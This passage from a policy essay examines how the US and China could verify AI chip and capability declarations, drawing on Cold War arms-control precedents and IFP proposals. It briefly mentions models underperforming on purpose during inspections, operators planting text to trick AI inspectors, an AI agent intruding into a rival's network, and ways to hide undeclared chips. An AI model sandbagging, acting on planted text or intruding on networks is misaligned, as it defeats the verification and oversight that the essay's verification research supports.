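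Iraq's case was more extreme. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, so he had reason to fear what the inspectors would learn. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A rival could make the same mistake about an AI company that turned inspectors away to protect its model weights.

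Careful design sometimes resolves the conflict. In talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. A later proposal gave inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

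### Revealing a hidden strength

A state may also want its rival to know about a strength it has kept secret. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study capabilities that can stop working once a rival knows about them, such as a way of disabling missiles through a flaw in their software. They argue that revealing such a capability can still be worthwhile in a long peacetime competition, depending on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could respond.

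Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast interview, Austin Long explains that the United States kept its tracking ability secret in the 1960s because few other sources gave such good warning of a major war, and because it expected the Soviets to fix the weakness easily if they learned of it. The Soviets learned the secret from a spy ring and then built longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay near home under the protection of other forces.

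By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of this ability, and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress, confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew about the problem. Long thinks this openness was fairly effective in shaping the competition. He is more doubtful about revealing a capability in a crisis, since the rival may back down, fix the weakness and return two years later.

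This reasoning considers what benefits the state that reveals a capability, which does not always make war less likely. Telling Moscow that its missile submarines were vulnerable may have discouraged it from competing at sea, but it also gave Moscow a reason to fear a first strike. An AI developer that proved its model could find submarines would cause the same fear.

How a state reveals a capability also matters. Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a rival may dismiss a bare claim, while a full demonstration helps it find countermeasures. A state can sometimes avoid both problems by showing the effect and hiding the mechanism. For example, Holmes (2020) writes in *Article Review 145* that a navy can convince others that its missile can hit ships at a certain distance while withholding the technical data. Similarly, OpenAI published proofs from an unreleased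 model. Anyone with the right software can check many of them, but the proofs don't reveal how to build the model.

### Declaring chips and declaring abilities

A compute declaration would list the number and type of AI chips a country has at each site. Large data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, but the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes. Outsiders can therefore check how many chips a country has much more easily than what it uses them for.

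The security risk of such a declaration differs between countries. An exact address helps a saboteur, but satellites have already found most of the largest American sites. Chinese sites are less well known, so a declaration would reveal more about them. China would also face Britain's old problem that a low figure would confirm its weakness, and an accurate figure might expose smuggled chips.

The United States would give up little military advantage by declaring its computing power, because its chips would still work and a rival couldn't quickly match them. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Confirming that lead might discourage China from racing, or make it more afraid. A declaration would be more reassuring if it included how much of the computing power served ordinary customers, although that is the hardest part for outsiders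 to check.

A capability declaration would describe what a country's best models can do. This is harder to verify than computing power, for a reason that Coe and Vaynman illustrate with nuclear weapons. Making the nuclear material takes a few large plants that are difficult to disguise, but turning it into a weapon is a smaller, quicker job that a state can pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Computing power is like the plants, and developing a new capability is more like the work on the weapon.

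A developer can prove that its model has an ability by having the model solve a problem that the rival sets and sending back only the answer. Proving that no model in the company has that ability would reassure a nervous rival, but it is much harder. An inspector would have to search the company's servers, which also hold its weights and methods, and rule out the possibility that a model was underperforming on purpose.

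A state's decision to reveal an ability also depends on what the ability does. A state whose model has found a flaw in a rival's network will probably keep quiet, because the rival could patch the flaw. If a model halves the time needed to develop new materials, the rival has nothing to patch. It might learn that the speed-up is possible and invest more in its own research, but this reduces the leader's advantage less than publishing the method would.

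### Checking chips against electricity

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips at one site, and each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, for a total of about 140 megawatts. If the site draws 300 megawatts, the country would need to explain the other 160, which could run about 114,000 more chips.

There could be an innocent explanation, such as ordinary cloud servers sharing the site or the chips needing more power than assumed. Even at 2 kilowatts each, the declared chips would need only 200 megawatts, well short of 300.

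Estimates from satellite images also have a margin of error. If the true figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate, an estimate of 300 megawatts could mean anything from 214 to 420. Even the low end is more than the declared chips need, whereas an estimate of 200 megawatts would be consistent with an honest declaration. Satellite images can therefore indicate a very large discrepancy at one site but not a modest one. A meter on the site's power supply would be much more accurate, but the country would have to allow it.

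A country that wanted to cheat could spread undeclared chips over many sites. If it had ten sites of 100,000 chips each, adding 10% to every site would give it 100,000 more, and no single site would look suspicious from orbit. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, those extra chips would be enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, provided the developer can train across sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

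Meters can't monitor undeclared sites, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for them using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and chip supply chain records. Some of the computing power will be abroad. IFP reports that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A declaration limited to Chinese territory would omit those chips, so each country should also list the computing power its companies rent abroad.

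Electricity use gives only a rough idea of what the chips are doing. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step and cause large peaks in power use, while serving customers tends to use less power and use it more evenly. IFP says early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be easy if the operator isn't hiding anything. It is an open question whether this works against an operator who disguises one as the other. Even correctly identifying a training run wouldn't show whether it was for a customer service model or a military one.

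Power data also don't reflect gains from better chips and algorithms. IFP says that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If so, after a year of flat power use, a site could train a model that would have needed ten times as many chips at the start of the year.

### Other methods and how ready they are

Some methods could let a rival check what chips do without seeing everything. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs code the computer's owner can't secretly alter. It can sign a record of that code with a key stored in the hardware, and an outsider can check the signature. Nvidia's chips already have limited features of this kind, called Confidential Computing. A rival would still have to trust the chip's maker, which would be hard for a Chinese inspector checking an American chip.

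Recomputation works like a tax audit. The operator logs its work, and an automated system picks some pieces at random, runs them again and compares the results. If 500 of the logged pieces are false and the system reruns 1% of the log, it has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one false piece. If only ten are false, the chance is about 10%. Recomputation would miss work that the operator never logged, but a power meter might show that the chips had used more energy than the logged work required.

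An AI inspector could read sensitive records, report only whether the operator had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The operator might plant text in the records to trick it, so IFP expects a constant contest between inspectors and evaders. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights, but they are far too slow for frontier models. ZPrize, an industry competition, paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs, and average gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold. If a proof took 10,000 times as much computing as the original task, an 11-fold gain would still leave it needing about 900 times as much.

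| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Roughly how many chips are running | Meters exist; identifying disguised work is unproven | Tampering and disguise |
| Chip records and secure enclaves | What code ran on a chip | Limited versions on current chips | Trust in the chip's maker |
| Recomputation | Whether logged work is genuine | Early research | Work missing from the log |
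| Human inspection | Number and type of chips | Long used for weapons, not for AI | Inspectors see other secrets |
| AI inspectors | Whether records show a violation | Early research | Trickery by the operator |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Which model produced an output | Work on small tasks | Computing cost |

In the second half of 2026, IFP judged that none of the AI-specific methods were mature and that most of the promising ones were not yet working prototypes. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on them. The methods can also weaken security, because extra monitoring equipment can give thieves another way into a data centre.

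### A verification consortium

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led by CAISI and industry, to speed up this work. It would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, give grants to technical teams, and let researchers experiment on real hardware. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so most universities can't afford realistic tests. The consortium would later coordinate a pilot data centre to test whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost.

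The best part of the plan is a competition in which teams try to cheat and to catch each other cheating. Each team would run real AI work on a small cluster, under one megawatt, and sign mock agreements with the others, for example to run finished models but not to pre-train new ones. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement undetected and to teams that proved someone else had broken one. This would test the methods against people trying to defeat them. IFP admits that no competition can match what a major intelligence service would try.

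IFP also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build complete prototypes. It cites Project Vela, in which the agency prepared to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

The obvious weakness is that China may not trust verification equipment developed under American leadership. IFP recognises this but thinks speed matters more than foreign involvement. That seems right for basic research but not for equipment that would go into a Chinese data centre. The consortium could develop early versions alone and then publish the designs, so Chinese engineers could test them and build their own.

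### What rivals could discuss at least risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four dangers of working with a rival. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judge work on verification methods and shared protocols less risky than work on shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

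Verification research can avoid most of the dangers because it confirms a claim someone has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't make the next model better. The main danger is a hidden backdoor that would let one side cheat while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Protocols that only record what both sides already know are safer still. Joint tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons are much riskier, since the test questions themselves can reveal secrets.

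The Cold War offers precedents for sharing this narrowly. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and each side was safer if the other had them. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out ways of checking a treaty. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with approved sensors of limited resolution.

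An AI version of the 1988 experiment could be small. Each side would run a series of ordinary computing jobs on a cluster of older chips, and the other would try to identify the jobs from power data alone. Both sides would learn how far to trust the method before relying on it in a dispute, without having to share a model.

The United States and China held a government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's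 *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

An incident channel is a good place to start because neither government has to declare its chips or open a data centre to inspection. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network, a quick message could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, the kind of shared protocol Bucknall and colleagues favour. They should also test the channel with routine messages, since they are unlikely to trust a warning sent through a channel they have never used.

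For the dialogue itself, IFP recommends common guidelines on managing the risks of automated AI research, and a first discussion of which verification methods each side might accept. The guidelines could build on the voluntary safety commitments that companies from both countries signed in Seoul in 2024. IFP also suggests discussing whether the two states should check each other directly or use a third party. A third party could see everything and report only whether a declaration was true, but each state would still have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

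### The sceptics' case

Critics of arms control doubt that verification would change much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on a rival's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It also doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. The argument is about arms control in general, but it would also apply to a false chip declaration, because the meter would achieve nothing if American officials saw the 300 megawatts and decided not to mention them.

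Another danger is deception. When the United States revealed that its stealth aircraft worked, it apparently also fed the Soviets false information about how they worked. Green and Long recommend that governments consider such deception. That may be good advice for protecting a weapon, but it would ruin a declaration meant to reassure, because a rival that caught one lie would have reason to doubt every later figure.

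A related worry is that exchange helps the weaker side. A trailing state could learn which abilities are within reach, and copying them is easier than discovering them. This is a strong reason not to share methods, detailed test results or the current split of training compute with a rival. It is a much weaker reason to withhold chip counts, because the United States is more open than China and would probably learn more from an equal exchange of site lists. Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern in the Cold War, when the United States favoured inspections and the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them.

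That imbalance may also be why China would refuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the technical problems of verification matter only once both sides are open to a deal. But verification methods take years to develop, so governments that wait for the politics to improve may have none ready to use.

The sceptics are right that detecting a violation is not the same as responding to it, but governments could agree on the response in advance. For example, a state that couldn't explain a large discrepancy within 30 days would have to admit inspectors, and if it refused, the other state would stop sharing its own figures. An agreement to declare chips without limiting them also carries less risk than a disarmament treaty, because neither side gives up any chips. If China declared 100,000 chips and had 200,000, the United States would be misinformed,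 but it would still have all its own chips and its own intelligence estimate.

The two governments could begin by exchanging year-old chip totals for a few large sites that both can already see by satellite. A saboteur would learn almost nothing new from these figures. Each side could compare the other's declarations with its own estimates, and see how the other reacts to an awkward question, before either had to declare a site that its rival hadn't found.
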